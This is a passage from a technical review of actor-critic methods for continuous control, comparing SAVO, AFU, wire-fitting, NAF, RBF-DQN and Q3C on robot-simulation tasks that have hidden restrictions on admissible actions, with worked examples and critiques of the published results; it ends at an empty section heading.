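The examples so far used exact Q-functions. In real training, the agent learns its critic from data, so a poor result may come from wrong values, a poor search over accurate values, or both. Jain and colleagues modified standard robot simulations so that many actions silently fail, and compared several ways of searching the critic for the best action. They also removed part of the search from an agent that had learned its task well, which helps separate the two causes.

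### The restricted locomotion tasks

The four tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each of them the environment replaces inadmissible actions before they reach the robot.

| Task | Action components | Replacement for an inadmissible action |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Torques at thigh, leg and foot | Zero torque at every joint |
| Walker, a two-legged robot | The same three torques for each leg | Zero torque at every joint |
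| Inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart | Force on the cart | A force of −1, which pushes the cart left |
| Inverted double pendulum, two linked poles on a cart | Force on the cart | A force of −1, which pushes the cart left |

The admissible set consists of balls at random positions in the action space. In the pendulum tasks, the action has one component, so the balls are intervals. Jain and colleagues tuned the sizes of the balls so that the remaining actions suffice to solve each task, and they compare the restriction to wear and tear in hardware. The environment checks only the action, so the set is the same in every state.

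The agent observes only rewards and next states and receives no information about this set. The published algorithm stores the action the agent proposed, so its critic has to learn the flat areas that void actions create.

In Hopper and Walker, a replaced action leaves the joints without torque for 0.008 seconds, and friction slows the robot down. The same rule would have made the pendulum tasks trivial. The best force on the cart is often zero when the pole is upright, so an agent could do well largely by proposing inadmissible actions, which are easy to find. The pendulum tasks instead replace inadmissible actions with a force of −1, which pushes the cart left for 0.02 seconds and disturbs a balanced pole. In states where the cart should move left anyway, however, every inadmissible proposal may be a good one.

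The environment enforces the restriction completely, but the agent has no information about it. The experiments test whether the agent finds the best admissible action. They do not test safety, because the agent can propose thousands of inadmissible actions during training, losing only a moment each time.

### SAVO: several actors and a raised floor

Jain and colleagues propose SAVO (successive actors for value optimization), which keeps TD3's critics and adds actors that search for a better action than the main actor's choice. With three actors, as in most of the experiments, a decision works as follows.

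1. The main actor outputs an action $a_0$ for the current state.
2. Another actor receives the state and $a_0$, and outputs $a_1$.
3. A further actor receives the state, $a_0$ and $a_1$, and outputs $a_2$.
4. The critic evaluates all three actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value.

The same procedure selects the next action in the critic's learning target, so a better search also improves the targets. During training, the agent adds exploration noise to each candidate before comparing them, and then to the chosen action.

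The main actor follows the gradient of the critic, as in TD3. Each additional actor follows the gradient of a different function, called a surrogate, in which the values of all actions worse than the best earlier candidate rise to that candidate's value:

$$\Psi_i(s,a) = \max\Big\{Q(s,a),\; \max_{j<i} Q(s,a_j)\Big\}.$$

In the two-peak example, suppose the main actor has stopped at −0.6, where the value is 0.4. The surrogate for the next actor equals 0.4 everywhere except between about 0.46 and 0.74, where it rises to 1.0. This removes the lower peak, so the next actor cannot get stuck there. But the surrogate is flat over 86 per cent of the range, and an actor that starts in the flat part receives no gradient.

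SAVO therefore trains a neural network to approximate each surrogate, and the additional actor follows the network's gradient. The network learns from two actions per state, the one the agent selected and the one the additional actor proposed. A smooth network that fits a low value at one action and a higher value at the other slopes upwards between them, even where the exact surrogate is flat.

This works once a candidate has reached a better region. If all candidates in the two-peak state lie near −0.6, both training values are about 0.4 and contain no information about the peak at 0.6. Exploration noise, experience from similar states or the accidental slopes of an untrained network must first move a candidate there.

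#### The two theorems

One theorem is that each surrogate has at most as many local optima as the one before. Raising all values below a threshold to that threshold can remove peaks but cannot create new ones, provided that flat stretches do not count as peaks. The theorem applies to the exact surrogates, but the actors follow learned approximations. It also does not determine how many peaks remain. If a function has peaks of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 and the main actor is at the lowest, the next surrogate still has two peaks, and an actor can get stuck at 0.7.

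The other theorem is the convergence claim discussed earlier, whose proof shows only that the policy stops changing. Jain and colleagues claim convergence to the optimal policy in the main text of their October 2024 preprint, revised a year later, but in the appendix they restate this as convergence to some final policy. For example, if every candidate in the two-peak state is −0.6, the policy has converged in the sense of the proof but earns 0.4 instead of 1.0. The proof also assumes a finite number of policies, which is not true of continuous actions.

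The selection rule does guarantee a more modest property. Since the main actor's action is always among the candidates,

$$\max_{i} Q(s,a_i) \ge Q(s,a_0),$$

so by the critic's own estimate the selected action is never worse than the main actor's. If the critic is exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the main actor alone. With a learned critic, taking a maximum over candidates can also favour an action whose value the critic overestimates.

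### Comparisons with other searches

Jain and colleagues compared SAVO with other searches on seven tasks, with ten training runs for each. Four were the restricted locomotion tasks. The other three, a grid world and two recommender systems, have long lists of discrete actions. In these tasks the agent outputs a continuous vector and the environment executes the listed action closest to it, which also produces a landscape with many peaks.

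SAVO had the best performance profile across the seven tasks combined, where the profile is a curve showing the share of runs above each normalised score. The profile includes tasks other than restricted locomotion, but SAVO also did better in the locomotion tasks than the alternatives that search near a single actor.

#### Sampling near the actor

The simplest alternative is to sample a few actions from a Gaussian around the actor's output and take the one with the highest Q-value. Unlike ordinary exploration noise, these samples can change the decision directly. But they help only if one lands in a better region, and the good actions in the restricted tasks are often far apart.

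This becomes harder as the number of action components grows. Suppose every component runs from −1 to 1 and the good actions form one ball of radius 0.5. The ball covers half of the action space with one component, 6.5 per cent with three, as in Hopper, and 0.13 per cent with six, as in Walker. Wide sampling therefore rarely hits the ball, while narrow sampling stays near the old peak. The radius is illustrative, but the example agrees with the remark by Jain and colleagues that random variation around the actor does not produce good enough candidates in high dimensions.

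#### Ensembles

An ensemble trains several actors on the same critic from different starting points and again takes the best candidate. How well this works depends on the number of basins of attraction. In the two-peak example, three starting points drawn independently and uniformly from the range have a 12 per cent chance of all falling into the worse basin. If there are ten equally wide basins and only one contains the best action, all three actors have a 73 per cent chance of missing that basin.

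SAVO did better than the ensemble in the pooled results. In principle, its later actors have an advantage because the surrogates remove peaks no higher than the values earlier actors have reached, while two members of an ensemble can climb the same peak.

An ablation supports the idea that the order of the actors matters. It used one actor that output all three candidates as a single vector, three times as long as one action. This variant worked only in the two pendulum tasks, where the vector has three components; for Walker it would have 18.

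#### Global search and Greedy Actor-Critic

Jain and colleagues also tested cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples actions and concentrates on the best ones. It searches more widely than gradient-based maximisation but evaluates the critic many times per decision, whereas SAVO with three actors evaluates it three times.

Greedy Actor-Critic does much of this work during training. One policy proposes a broad range of actions, and the main actor learns to output those with the highest values. *Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) presented an early version, in which the actor gradually increases the probability of near-maximal actions. The method learned the optimal policy in a toy problem whose true values have two peaks, while methods that restrict the shape of the Q-function performed poorly.

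This success did not fully carry over to the seven tasks, where SAVO outperformed both Greedy Actor-Critic and a variant with TD3's exploration and updates. Jain and colleagues argue that the main actor can still get stuck at a local optimum.

#### Soft actor-critic

In the main text of their preprint, Jain and colleagues rank SAC above TD3 and below SAVO, but their appendix reports that TD3 beat SAC in the restricted Hopper and the restricted double pendulum. Adding SAVO's extra actors to SAC improved it considerably in the double pendulum, although that version was preliminary and used the mean of each stochastic policy as its candidate action.

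#### The unrestricted controls

TD3 and most of the other baselines performed about as well as SAVO without the restrictions, but worse than SAVO with them. The networks were therefore large enough for the basic tasks, and the settings were reasonable.

Plots of the learned Q-functions fit this explanation. In ordinary Hopper, high values form one large region that an actor can reach by following the gradient, while in restricted Hopper they form several separate peaks. But the plots compress three action components into two, which distorts distances, and the plotting method can add some roughness.

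The controls do not rule out that TD3 does worse because its critic is worse. Besides creating extra peaks, a restriction introduces sharp jumps that the critic has to learn and wastes part of the agent's experience on actions with identical effects.

Jain and colleagues also compared SAVO with TD3 on three tasks with no artificial restriction, in which a simulated robotic hand opens a door, uses a hammer or turns a pen. SAVO learned faster in all three. They suspect that the landscapes have many peaks because slightly different finger movements can lead to grasping, missing or dropping an object. If so, local optima are a problem beyond the specially constructed tasks, but faster learning is only indirect evidence that these optima exist.

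#### Target noise and other design choices

Restoring TD3's target noise lowered SAVO's performance, as the earlier calculation with narrow peaks would suggest. Jain and colleagues count removing this noise among the three most important design choices, along with the succession of actors and the learned surrogates.

This complicates the comparison with TD3. The list of baselines does not include a TD3 agent without target noise. If the TD3 baseline used its normal noise, part of SAVO's advantage may come from more accurate targets rather than from the additional actors.

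Removing the earlier candidates from each actor's input had little effect except in the grid world. The surrogates already contain the earlier candidates' values, so an actor can benefit from those values without receiving the actions as input.

### Removing the extra actors from a trained agent

In the most informative experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a SAVO agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removed the two additional actors and let the main actor choose every action. The return dropped significantly.

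Both versions of the agent have the same critic, so differences in target noise, training data or the critic's accuracy cannot explain why one does better. The full agent relies on the critic to choose among its candidates, so it should also have performed poorly if the critic's values had been badly wrong. The critic was good enough to support excellent behaviour, but the main actor did not find the actions that produced it.

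The main actor had not learned from the others during training because its update uses only the critic's gradient at its own output. The agent as a whole can therefore improve while the main actor stays where it is.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The critic estimates the return assuming that all three actors will still be available at later steps. Once the main actor is alone, a few poor choices can lead the robot into states it rarely visited during training, where both networks are less reliable. A large drop in return could therefore come from an actor that is stuck in many states or in only a few important ones.

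A more direct measurement would be to freeze the critic, sample states and compare the Q-value of the main actor's choice with the best value on a dense grid of actions. This would take little computation for the pendulum tasks, where the action has only one component. Jain and colleagues show this comparison for individual states. In the restricted inverted pendulum, the main actor chooses an action at a lower peak while a later candidate reaches a higher one, and an ordinary TD3 agent also chooses an action at a lower peak of its own final critic.

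The removal test covers only decisions made after training. When TD3 learns alone, a stuck actor also lowers the critic's targets and changes which data the agent collects. Comparing the reduced SAVO agent with a TD3 agent trained from the start would roughly indicate the size of this additional loss, since both act with a single actor but only the SAVO agent trained with better maximisation.

### More actors, more time, and resets

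Additional actors helped most when there were few of them. In a pendulum task and the grid world, the first ones brought the largest improvements, and the gains levelled off as the agent's choices approached the best available. Jain and colleagues also report the cost for a MuJoCo comparison:

| Agent | GPU memory | Return | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 619 MB | 1,108 | 0.062 s |
| SAVO, 3 actors | 640 MB | 2,927 | 0.088 s |
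| SAVO, 5 actors | 681 MB | 3,517 | 0.122 s |

Three actors increase the inference time by 42 per cent and five almost double it, while memory use barely changes. The delay is difficult to avoid because each actor needs the outputs of the earlier ones, whereas an ensemble could compute its candidates in parallel. The extra time is probably acceptable in a recommender system, but it may not be in a robot that needs a new torque every few milliseconds.

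Restarting the networks would avoid the delay, since the finished agent would still have only one actor. The idea comes from work on primacy bias, an agent's tendency to keep behaviour it learned from its earliest data. In the unsuccessful reset experiment mentioned earlier, the restarts came every 200,000, 500,000 or one million iterations, and the agent kept its stored experience and learned from it again.

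Jain and colleagues ran this experiment in the grid world, where the agent has to clear mines with the right tools on its way to a goal. The landscape there is difficult because actions with very different effects can lie close together. Restricted Hopper has fewer and wider peaks, so it may behave differently. The result shows that resets do not work in every environment, but it is weak evidence about hidden restrictions on torques.

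The results on restricted locomotion seem to come mainly from one research community. Korkmaz and colleagues, who share a laboratory with some of SAVO's developers, tested a method without an actor on stricter versions of these tasks and criticise SAVO for its added computation and delay. An independent replication with new admissible sets would be useful, because the ball sizes were tuned by hand.

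### AFU: a critic that does not depend on the actor

A different remedy is to stop using the actor in the critic's targets. Perrin-Gilbert (2024), in *AFU*, short for actor-free updates, trains a network $V(s)$ to estimate the highest Q-value in each state directly. A second network, $A(s,a)$, estimates how far an action falls short of the best one, so its output should never be positive. The two networks learn to satisfy

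$$V(s) + A(s,a) \approx Q(s,a).$$

A correct sum $V + A$ does not by itself determine the maximum, because if $V$ is 10 too high, $A$ can be 10 too low for every action. AFU therefore moves both networks down by a full step when the sum is too high, but when the sum is too low, it moves $A$ up by a full step and $V$ by only a fraction $1-\varrho$ of its step. Over many updates, $V$ drifts down and $A$ drifts up. The drift ends when $A$ reaches zero at the best action, because $V$ alone must then equal that action's value.

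On a smooth test function with one state variable and one action component, settings of $\varrho$ from 0.2 to 0.7 gave accurate maxima, while 0.05 gave overestimates. Perrin-Gilbert also points out that the maximum is easier to track than the action that attains it. Suppose the right-hand peak in the two-peak example grows slowly from 0.3 to 0.5 during training while the left-hand one stays at 0.4. The maximum rises smoothly from 0.4 to 0.5, but the best action jumps from −0.6 to 0.6, and an actor would have to cross the valley between the peaks to follow it.

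The agent still needs an actor to choose its actions, and an accurate critic does not prevent that actor from getting stuck. Perrin-Gilbert demonstrates this with SAC in a task that has a single state, a single step and the reward

$$R(a) = 0 \;\text{ for } -1 \le a < -0.6, \qquad R(a) = 5 - 100\,(a-0.1)^2 \;\text{ for } -0.6 \le a \le 1.$$

The best action is 0.1, with a reward of 5. To the left of it, the reward falls to −44 at −0.6 and then jumps to 0. The actions below −0.6 resemble void actions with a harmless default, and SAC gets trapped there.

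Early in training the policy is broad, and it does better by moving into the region where every action earns 0, because the reward averaged evenly over all actions from −0.6 to 1 is about −17. Later the policy becomes narrow and would earn about 4.2 at SAC's final level of randomness if it were centred on 0.1, but the steep drop beside the zero-reward region pushes it away from the better actions.

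SAC began with 1,000 random actions in this task, and after 20,000 steps its critic closely matched the true rewards, but the actor settled on a poor action. When Perrin-Gilbert fixed the most likely action at 0, the actor reached a much lower loss, which confirms that a better policy existed by SAC's own criterion. This task tests maximisation more cleanly than removing actors from SAVO does, because the true values are known and no later states can affect the result. The task is also much simpler than controlling a robot with several joints.

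The first version of AFU uses the same kind of actor as SAC and fails the same way, although its critic learns independently of the actor. The revised version, AFU-beta, trains another output to predict where the best action lies. This output learns from actions, taken from stored experience or the current policy, whose Q-value exceeds the estimated maximum. If the critic's gradient at a sampled action points away from the predicted location, and that action is not already among the best, the algorithm removes the part that points away.

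In the one-state task, where actions have a single component, this removes the misleading gradient completely, and AFU-beta quickly finds 0.1. Unlike an ordinary actor update, the correction can use a good action that the agent tried long ago. It works only if the data or the current samples contain such an action and the critic has learned its value.

On seven standard MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each, both versions of AFU were competitive with SAC and TD3 and performed similarly to each other. Perrin-Gilbert suggests that local optima may be rare in these tasks, which is consistent with the unrestricted controls for SAVO. The tests therefore do not show whether AFU-beta's advantage would appear in restricted Hopper or Walker.

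### Other ways to reduce dependence on one actor

*Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* separates the policy that acts from the policy that the critic evaluates. The acting policy changes slowly along the gradient, which helps keep training stable, while a greedier search improves the policy that the critic evaluates. This could protect the learning targets from a stuck actor. But the one-state task shows that good values are not enough if the acting policy still has to cross a valley by gradient ascent.

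*Learning in Complex Action Spaces Without Policy Gradients* (Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakicevic, 2025) presents QMLE, a method that avoids policy gradients. QMLE performed strongly on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, even compared with leading actor-critic methods. The result supports QMLE as a general alternative to policy gradients, but it provides little evidence about how QMLE handles hidden gaps in the action space, because the tasks normally allow the full range of each action component.

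Work on cooperating agents has produced an idea closer to SAVO. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han) addresses the case in which the best action changes as the value function changes during training. The method learns a succession of additional value functions to retain other high-value actions, and the agents continue to try these actions with some probability. A second-best action therefore remains available if its value later becomes the highest.

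## Simulations of Q-functions whose maximum can be read off

An agent doesn't need an actor if its Q-function has a form whose maximum is easy to compute. It can read the best action off the function, both to act and to compute learning targets, so no search can get stuck at a local maximum. The main difficulty is then fitting the function well, because the action that maximises a badly fitted function may be a bad one.

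### Wire-fitting

Baird and Klopf (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning with High-Dimensional, Continuous Actions*, proposed an early form of this kind, called wire-fitting. A network receives the state and outputs $N$ control-points, which are candidate actions $\hat a_i$ with values $y_i$. As the state changes, each control-point moves along a curve, the wire of the name. The value of any other action is a weighted average of the control-point values:

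$$f(a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(a)\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i(a)},\qquad w_i(a)=\frac{1}{\lVert a-\hat a_i\rVert^2+c\,(y_{\max}-y_i)}.$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the highest control-point value and $c \ge 0$ sets the amount of smoothing. A control-point has more weight the closer it lies to the action and the closer its value is to $y_{\max}$.

The maximum of this function lies at a control-point, so finding it requires only a comparison of $N$ numbers. Wherever all weights are finite, $f(a)$ is an average with positive weights, so $f(a)\le y_{\max}$. At the control-point with the highest value, both terms in the denominator of its weight are zero. As the action approaches this point, the weight grows without limit and the average tends to $y_{\max}$, which is the function's value there. With $c=0$, the other control-points also have infinite weight at their own locations, but the function takes their own lower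 values there. If two control-points with different values share a location, the maximum is guaranteed to lie at a control-point only when $c$ is positive, because with $c=0$ their weights tie and the function returns their average.

Take three control-points at −0.6, 0 and 0.6 with values 0.4, 0 and 1, and let $c=0.1$. At $a=0.5$ the weights are

$$w_1=\frac{1}{1.21+0.06}\approx 0.79,\qquad w_2=\frac{1}{0.25+0.1}\approx 2.86,\qquad w_3=\frac{1}{0.01}=100,$$

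so $f(0.5)\approx(0.4\times 0.79+100)/103.64\approx 0.968$. Other actions and other amounts of smoothing give these values:

| Action | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.400 | 0.377 | 0.440 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.663 |
| 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.968 | 0.989 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Smoothing distorts the function at the lower control-points, strongly for $c=1$, but never at the highest. With $c=0.1$, the function still has a lower peak of about 0.38 near −0.75. An actor starting left of −0.08 would climb to this peak, whereas comparing the control-points gives 0.6 immediately.

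Learning also works differently from an actor's update. Suppose the third control-point lies at 0.5 and has a value of 0, so the agent prefers −0.6. Suppose also that the stored data include an action of 0.6 that earned a reward of 1. At 0.6, the control-point at 0.5 has 86 per cent of the weight, so reducing the error mainly raises its value. Once that value exceeds 0.4, the agent switches from −0.6 to 0.5 without passing through the valley. The agent still needs data from the better region, but such data do not change an actor's output while the critic's slope there stays zero.

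Baird and Klopf tested the idea on a simulated pole on a cart. After 60 seconds of random pushes, the agent balanced the pole indefinitely on an infinitely long track, but on a finite track it did not learn to control the cart consistently. They attribute this failure to the 0.02-second time step, since short time steps are a problem for Q-learning in general. Their agent computed its control-points from stored examples, which does not require evaluating the interpolation formula, so the experiment tested the choice among control-points but not the training of a network through the formula.

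Later studies reported poor or unstable results with wire-fitting, and according to Korkmaz and colleagues researchers had largely abandoned it by around 2007.

### Quadratic functions and radial basis functions

Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, chose a simpler form for their method NAF (normalized advantage functions):

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)-\tfrac12\,(a-\mu(s))^\top P(s)\,(a-\mu(s)).$$

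One network outputs the state's value $V(s)$, the best action $\mu(s)$ and a matrix $P(s)$. It builds $P$ as $LL^\top$, where $L$ is a triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries, so $P$ is positive definite. The subtracted term is therefore zero at $\mu(s)$ and positive everywhere else, which makes the maximum $V(s)$ and the learning target $r+\gamma V(s')$.

This form has exactly one peak in every state. For the earlier two-peak landscape, with a peak of 0.4 at −0.6 and one of 1.0 at 0.6, the best quadratic fit to evenly spread samples curves slightly upwards. NAF cannot represent upward curves, so its closest fit is an almost straight line, roughly $0.19+0.14a$. The exact maximum of this line within the range is at $a=1$, where the true value is only about 0.001.

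Real training data are not evenly spread. If most samples are near the agent's current action, a quadratic can fit the nearest peak well, and NAF behaves much like local search. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the quadratic form is more restrictive than a general network and suggest functions with several peaks as future work. On their simulated robot tasks, which had no gaps in the action range, NAF learned faster than actor-critic methods.

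Asadi, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Radial-Basis Value Functions for Continuous Control*, allow several peaks. Their algorithm, RBF-DQN, also interpolates between candidate actions, which they call centroids, but the weights depend only on distance:

$$Q(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\beta\lVert a-\hat a_i\rVert}\,v_i}{\sum_i e^{-\beta\lVert a-\hat a_i\rVert}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes each centroid's influence more local. The highest centroid does not have infinite weight here, so its neighbours lower the function's value there. With the same three points as before and $\beta=5$, the function is only 0.951 at 0.6. The agent therefore has to evaluate the formula at every centroid and compare the results.

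Asadi and colleagues prove that with one action component the maximum lies exactly at a centroid. With more components it may lie elsewhere. Take three centroids of value 1 at a distance of 1 from a central point, spaced evenly around it, and three centroids of value 0 at a distance of 2 in the same directions. With $\beta=1$ the central point has a value of 0.731 and the best centroids only 0.726. The gap is at most

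$$\Delta\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\lVert \hat a_{i^*}-\hat a_i\rVert}},$$

where $i^*$ is the centroid with the highest $v_i$ and $\Delta$ the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. Asadi and colleagues summarise this as a gap that shrinks exponentially with $\beta$. The rate depends on the spacing of the centroids, however. For a neighbour 0.1 away, one term of the sum is 0.27 at $\beta=10$ and 0.007 at $\beta=50$. Very large values of $\beta$ make the fit too local to generalise, and intermediate values worked best in their experiments. More centroids also helped, though the agent performed reasonably with as few as five.

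Over 20 runs on each of several standard tasks, RBF-DQN clearly outperformed NAF and was competitive with TD3 and SAC. Asadi and colleagues also used their function as the critic in DDPG. The actor still chose the actions, but the learning target used the best centroid instead of the actor's choice. This improved DDPG, which fits the earlier argument that an actor's poor choices also harm the critic's targets. But the comparison also changed the shape of the critic, so it does not isolate the effect of better targets.

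### How Q3C trains control-points

Korkmaz and colleagues returned to wire-fitting in Q3C (Q-learning for continuous control with control-points), presented at NeurIPS 2025. Q3C combines the interpolation formula with parts of TD3. For one state and one stored transition, the algorithm works as follows.

1. A generator network receives the state and outputs $N$ candidate actions, usually 20.
2. An estimator network receives the state and one candidate at a time, and outputs its value.
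3. The agent takes the candidate with the highest value and adds Gaussian noise of scale 0.1.
4. For the learning target, the algorithm finds the best candidate in the next state and adds clipped noise, as TD3 does. Two separate target networks compute the interpolated value of this noisy action, and the lower value enters the target.
5. Both current networks reduce their squared error on the action in the transition, plus a penalty on control-points that lie close together.

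In plain wire-fitting, one network outputs both actions and their values, so it can assign very different values to two nearly identical actions. Q3C's separate estimator corrects this by always giving identical actions in the same state the same value.

The interpolation uses only the $k$ control-points with the largest weights for the action in question, usually 10 of 20. Without this filter, every training example changes all control-points a little, including those far away. The penalty in the last step counters another tendency that Korkmaz and colleagues observed, the clustering of control-points at the edges of the action range:

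$$L_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{\lVert \hat a_i-\hat a_j\rVert+\varepsilon}.$$

For control-points at −0.6, 0 and 0.6, the penalty is about 1.4. Moving the middle one to 0.59 raises it to about 34 (ignoring the tiny constant $\varepsilon$), so near-duplicates incur a large penalty. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by a weight between 0.01 and 1, depending on the task.

When computing the weights, Q3C also rescales each state's control-point values to between 0 and 1, because a value difference of 500 would otherwise overwhelm action distances of about 1. In most tasks, the smoothing parameter $c$ starts at a chosen value and decays during training.

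The proof that the maximum lies at a control-point still holds with all of these changes. The best control-point still has infinite weight at its own location, so the filter keeps it there, and everywhere else an average over fewer points still cannot exceed $y_{\max}$. However, the function can now jump where one control-point replaces another among the $k$ largest weights.

The learning target is less exact than the maximum. Each of the two networks has its own control-points, so the best action for one may not be best for the other. The noise then moves the action off its peak. In the example with three control-points, moving from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the value from 1 to 0.85, and moving to 0.8 lowers it to 0.94. Jain and colleagues found that this noise hurt SAVO, but the published ablations of Q3C keep it.

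### Results on the restricted tasks

Korkmaz and colleagues tested Q3C on three tasks built like SAVO's, with hidden balls of admissible actions. The figures are mean final returns over ten training runs, with standard deviations.

| Algorithm | InvertedPendulumBox | HopperBox | HalfCheetahBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3C | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,974 ± 1,170 | 4,358 ± 1,503 |
| TD3 | 783 ± 349 | 1,407 ± 1,163 | 2,277 ± 2,037 |
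| NAF | 910 ± 120 | 462 ± 389 | 4,867 ± 1,488 |
| RBF-DQN | 862 ± 398 | 1,641 ± 797 | 2,238 ± 3,227 |
| Plain wire-fitting | 386 ± 308 | 170 ± 812 | −2,140 ± 4,702 |

Q3C has a higher mean return than TD3 in all three tasks, but the runs vary widely. In HopperBox its lead of 567 is only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, so ten new runs of each could easily reverse the order. In HalfCheetahBox the lead is 2.6 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. The pendulum result is convincing because all ten runs of Q3C reached the maximum return, while some runs of TD3 must have failed.

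The standard deviation of 398 reported for RBF-DQN on the pendulum task is either an error or measures something other than the spread between runs. The return in this task normally lies between 0 and 1,000, and ten numbers in that range with a mean of 862 cannot have a standard deviation above 364.

Q3C and plain wire-fitting both find the exact maximum of their fitted function, yet Q3C earns 1,974 in HopperBox and wire-fitting earns 170. An exact maximum is therefore not enough, and most of the difference must come from how well the control-points represent the task. RBF-DQN also solved the pendulum task less reliably than Q3C. Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that RBF-DQN does worse because its maximum may lie away from the centroids. This would not explain the pendulum result, because the pendulum has a single action component, and Asadi and colleagues proved that the maximum is exact in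 that case.

NAF's mean in HalfCheetahBox is 509 higher than Q3C's, a difference of less than one standard error. Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that a quadratic may represent the Q-function well enough there. NAF can represent only one peak, so its result fits poorly with the idea that TD3 fails because the restriction creates several peaks. NAF may have found a good region through its early data and then fitted that region locally, or TD3's trouble in this task may come more from unstable training than from local optima.

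#### SAC, PPO and training time

SAC also follows its critic's gradient, and it did well on these tasks. In a separate comparison, Korkmaz and colleagues ran each algorithm five times and measured how long it took to reach a fixed return and stay near it. They included PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that learns a stochastic policy from freshly collected experience.

| Task and required return | Q3C | SAC | PPO | NAF | TD3 |
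|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulumBox, 1,000 | 12.4 min | 16.5 min | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| HopperBox, 2,000 | 0.7 h | 1.3 h | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| HalfCheetahBox, 4,000 | 4 h | 6.6 h | 1.0 h | 7.2 h | not reached |

Q3C needed about 75 per cent of SAC's time in the pendulum task (the accompanying text gives 60 per cent) and between half and two thirds of it in the others. SAC still reached every threshold, so the restrictions do not cause all gradient-based actors to fail. The randomness of its policy may smooth the landscape enough for it to get past lower peaks. Korkmaz and colleagues do not regard SAC and PPO as direct tests of their idea, because SAC explores differently from Q3C and PPO typically needs more experience to learn. That is reasonable for explaining why TD3 fails, but SAC is a more relevant comparison than TD3 for an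 engineer choosing an algorithm. In HalfCheetahBox, PPO reached the required return in a quarter of Q3C's time.

On HopperBox, Q3C's mean over ten runs was 1,974, slightly below the required 2,000, so at least one run ended below the threshold. The 0.7 hours therefore probably describe only the successful runs.

#### Differences in tuning and in the tasks

Korkmaz and colleagues ran TD3, SAC and PPO with settings from a public collection, presumably tuned for the standard versions of the tasks, but they tuned Q3C for each restricted task. Q3C has three control-points in the pendulum task, 20 in HopperBox and 30 in HalfCheetahBox, and its smoothing starts at 1 in HopperBox but stays fixed at 0.000001 in HalfCheetahBox. With three control-points and $k=3$, the filter has no effect in the pendulum task, so the pendulum result, the clearest of the three, does not depend on it. Part of Q3C's lead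 over TD3 may come from this tuning, and tuning TD3 similarly would show how much.

The tasks also differ from those in the work on SAVO. Korkmaz and colleagues reduced the coefficient that scales the volume of the admissible balls from 1.65 to 1.25 for Hopper and from 1.0 to 0.25 for HalfCheetah, and left it unchanged for the pendulum. Because HalfCheetah has six action components, reducing the volume to a quarter shrinks the radius of each ball only to 79 per cent of its earlier value. In Hopper the radius shrinks to 91 per cent.

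Tighter restrictions are a fair way to make a test harder, but they mean the results cannot be compared with SAVO's published returns, and Korkmaz and colleagues did not run SAVO themselves. Results for a range of ball sizes would show whether Q3C's advantage grows steadily as the restriction tightens or appears only at the chosen settings.

It would also be simple to test the maximisation directly by freezing a trained Q3C network, training an ordinary actor on its interpolated values, and counting the states in which the actor misses the best control-point. The actor and the control-point maximisation would then use the same values, so neither tuning nor the critic's quality could explain a difference.

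### Unrestricted tasks and ablations

On seven standard tasks without hidden restrictions, Q3C was roughly comparable to TD3, except in Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, where it did clearly worse, averaging 3,698 ± 1,315 against TD3's 5,168 ± 674. This gap is 3.1 standard errors, which is larger than Q3C's lead in either HopperBox or HalfCheetahBox by the same measure. Q3C was also behind in Walker2d (3,977 ± 880 against 4,771 ± 560) and slightly ahead in Hopper (3,206 ± 407 against 3,113 ± 888).

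Q3C used 30 control-points on Ant, which has eight action components. An eight-dimensional box has 256 corners, so 30 points cannot cover it, and the generator has to place them well in every state. But the number of action components is not the whole explanation. In a preliminary test where a simulated robotic hand with 26 action components swings a hammer, Q3C with 70 control-points matched TD3's success rate and exceeded SAC's.

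RBF-DQN did much worse in the tests by Korkmaz and colleagues than in those by Asadi and colleagues, averaging only 782 in Walker2d. The two sets of tests measure different things, because Asadi and colleagues gave every algorithm 1,000 gradient updates per episode and compared them by episodes, while Korkmaz and colleagues compared them after a fixed number of environment steps.

Removing the actor did not make training faster on the ordinary tasks, because the interpolation cancels the time saved. In Hopper, Q3C took 58 minutes to reach the required return and TD3 took 33. Q3C also used slightly more memory, 27 MB against 24 MB. It saves memory only with much larger networks, by up to 40 per cent in a configuration with 7,000 control-points.

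In the ablations, Korkmaz and colleagues removed one component at a time.

| Version | Hopper | BipedalWalker | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Q3C | 3,206 | 290 | 3,977 | 9,469 |
| Values not computed from actions | 2,330 | 286 | 3,614 | 8,386 |
| No top-k filter | 3,037 | 180 | 3,168 | 8,961 |
| No separation penalty | 1,921 | −68 | 3,174 | 5,283 |
| No rescaling of values | 2,915 | 262 | 2,880 | 8,746 |
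| Plain wire-fitting | 1,988 | 70 | 2,462 | 7,546 |

The full version has the highest mean in every column, although several differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Removing the separation penalty reduces performance most in three of the four tasks. In those three, Q3C without the penalty does worse than plain wire-fitting, although Korkmaz and colleagues write that even the weakest variants outperform wire-fitting. The other components apparently work only when the control-points are spread out. For example, if all ten points that pass the filter are in the same corner, the fitted function contains little information about the rest of the range.

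All four tasks in this table are unrestricted, so the ablations do not show which component matters most when actions silently fail. The penalty may be even more important in that case, since good actions lie in separate regions, but it could also push control-points out of small admissible balls.

### The claim that control-points can represent any Q-function

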